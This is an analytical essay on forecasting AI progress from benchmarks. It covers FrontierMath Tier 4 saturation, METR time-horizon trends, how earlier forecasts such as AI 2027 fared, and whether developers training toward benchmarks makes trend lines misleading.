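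FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems with definite answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

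Those two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect mathematician scores 80%, and a curve fitted to the scores will flatten as if progress were ending. But correcting the problems could hardly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, so most of the gain must be real.

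Nobody could have predicted from Tier 4 scores alone at launch when the benchmark would be saturated, because 5% of 50 problems is only two or three successes. That May, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had described a more basic obstacle: nobody can forecast scores on tests hard enough for future systems, because those tests haven't been written yet.

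Saturation of one benchmark was also a poor predictor of performance on the next, harder one. In the same month that Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, which requires answers but not proofs, it completed only two of the 68 proofs in FrontierMath Erdős.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several well-informed forecasters underestimated gains on AI benchmarks. For example, a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that models would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but they reached 33%.

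In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviewed predictions for 2026 made on 14 January and found that those on software engineering were already much too conservative a month later. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. This proved wrong about six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, though ARC Prize still finds that brute-force systems need more actions.

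Forecasts of the pace of AI research were also low. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace. METR estimated about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The top of Greenblatt's forecast equals the bottom of that range.

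The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI development is AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. After GPT-5's release that August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for the model, and commenters compared them with the scenario. In AI 2027, the best score on the programming test SWE-bench was to reach 85% by the end of August. The actual best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the expected gain.

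One commenter, β-redex, noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. He doubted that any model would be eight times better by then. He was right. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes that November. But according to Naam, METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. The forecast was too high by a factor of about nine at the end of 2025 but apparently only a few months early, which can happen when a quantity doubles every few months.

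Some of AI 2027's predictions were too fast, but according to Zvi, METR's finding about Anthropic puts AI's speedup of AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

The sceptics have a mixed record too. In May 2025 Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejected a social media claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. OpenAI's figures mostly support him, since its agents still failed at most of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026. Their success rate had doubled by October, so he may not be right for much longer. The claim can't be settled conclusively because nobody defined "reasonable" or "messiest".

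The post on tenfold growth predicted that the time horizon would return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. This prediction is easier to check. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, so it would have to come in 2027 for the prediction to hold.

### What would make an announcement checkable?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a measured score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI's own figure agrees with it. Greg Brockman also remarked that future observers may see Astra as the arrival of AGI. No result could contradict that remark, so it is neither a measurement nor a proper forecast. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

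OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". One could turn this into a test by listing the kinds of work, specifying which people the system must outperform, and deciding how much of the list counts as "most". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of office tasks, but these scores can't show whether it outperforms humans without human scores on the same tasks.

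OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and having a date makes this goal easier to grade than most. An outsider would also need to know what research the system must do, how much help it may get, and who decides whether the work is good enough. Setting these criteria before the results are in would help, because a developer who sets them afterwards can choose definitions that fit the results. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and argues that companies should be required to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself.

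### Should one extend the line?

The case for extrapolation is that it has predicted progress better than most people's intuitions. The ECI projection was correct, and METR's exponential trend apparently held when METR added much longer tasks. Someone who extended the trend at the start of 2026 would have predicted progress more accurately than several experts who expected it to slow.

The usual objection is that developers train towards whatever people measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which developers take up a good benchmark and improve their scores on it until it saturates. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also competing over their time horizons on METR's chart. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished, but developers can still practise on similar ones, as they can with ARC puzzles. Such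 training would produce smooth trend lines that become less and less useful for predicting performance on other work.

Some evidence fits the objection. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high scores, with users complaining that it often misjudges what they want. User comments are an unreliable sample, but Naam has stronger evidence from the companies' internal records. He estimates that the horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Predicting the horizon from the ECI would give 33 times OpenAI's figure.

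A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real tasks grew at METR's current rate, it would reach the benchmark's present level in a year and a half. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about three years. Naam expects a longer delay, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company doesn't yet show that the gap will keep growing.

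For tasks that a computer can check, it seems reasonable to extend the current trend by a year, with a wide range around the forecast. Extending it to work that needs judgment requires evidence that AI systems improve at both kinds of work together, and METR's new tasks can start to provide that evidence. In November 2026, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. If that is still true when the time horizon has grown another tenfold, to around 400 hours, training towards the measure will be a much more convincing explanation of the trend.
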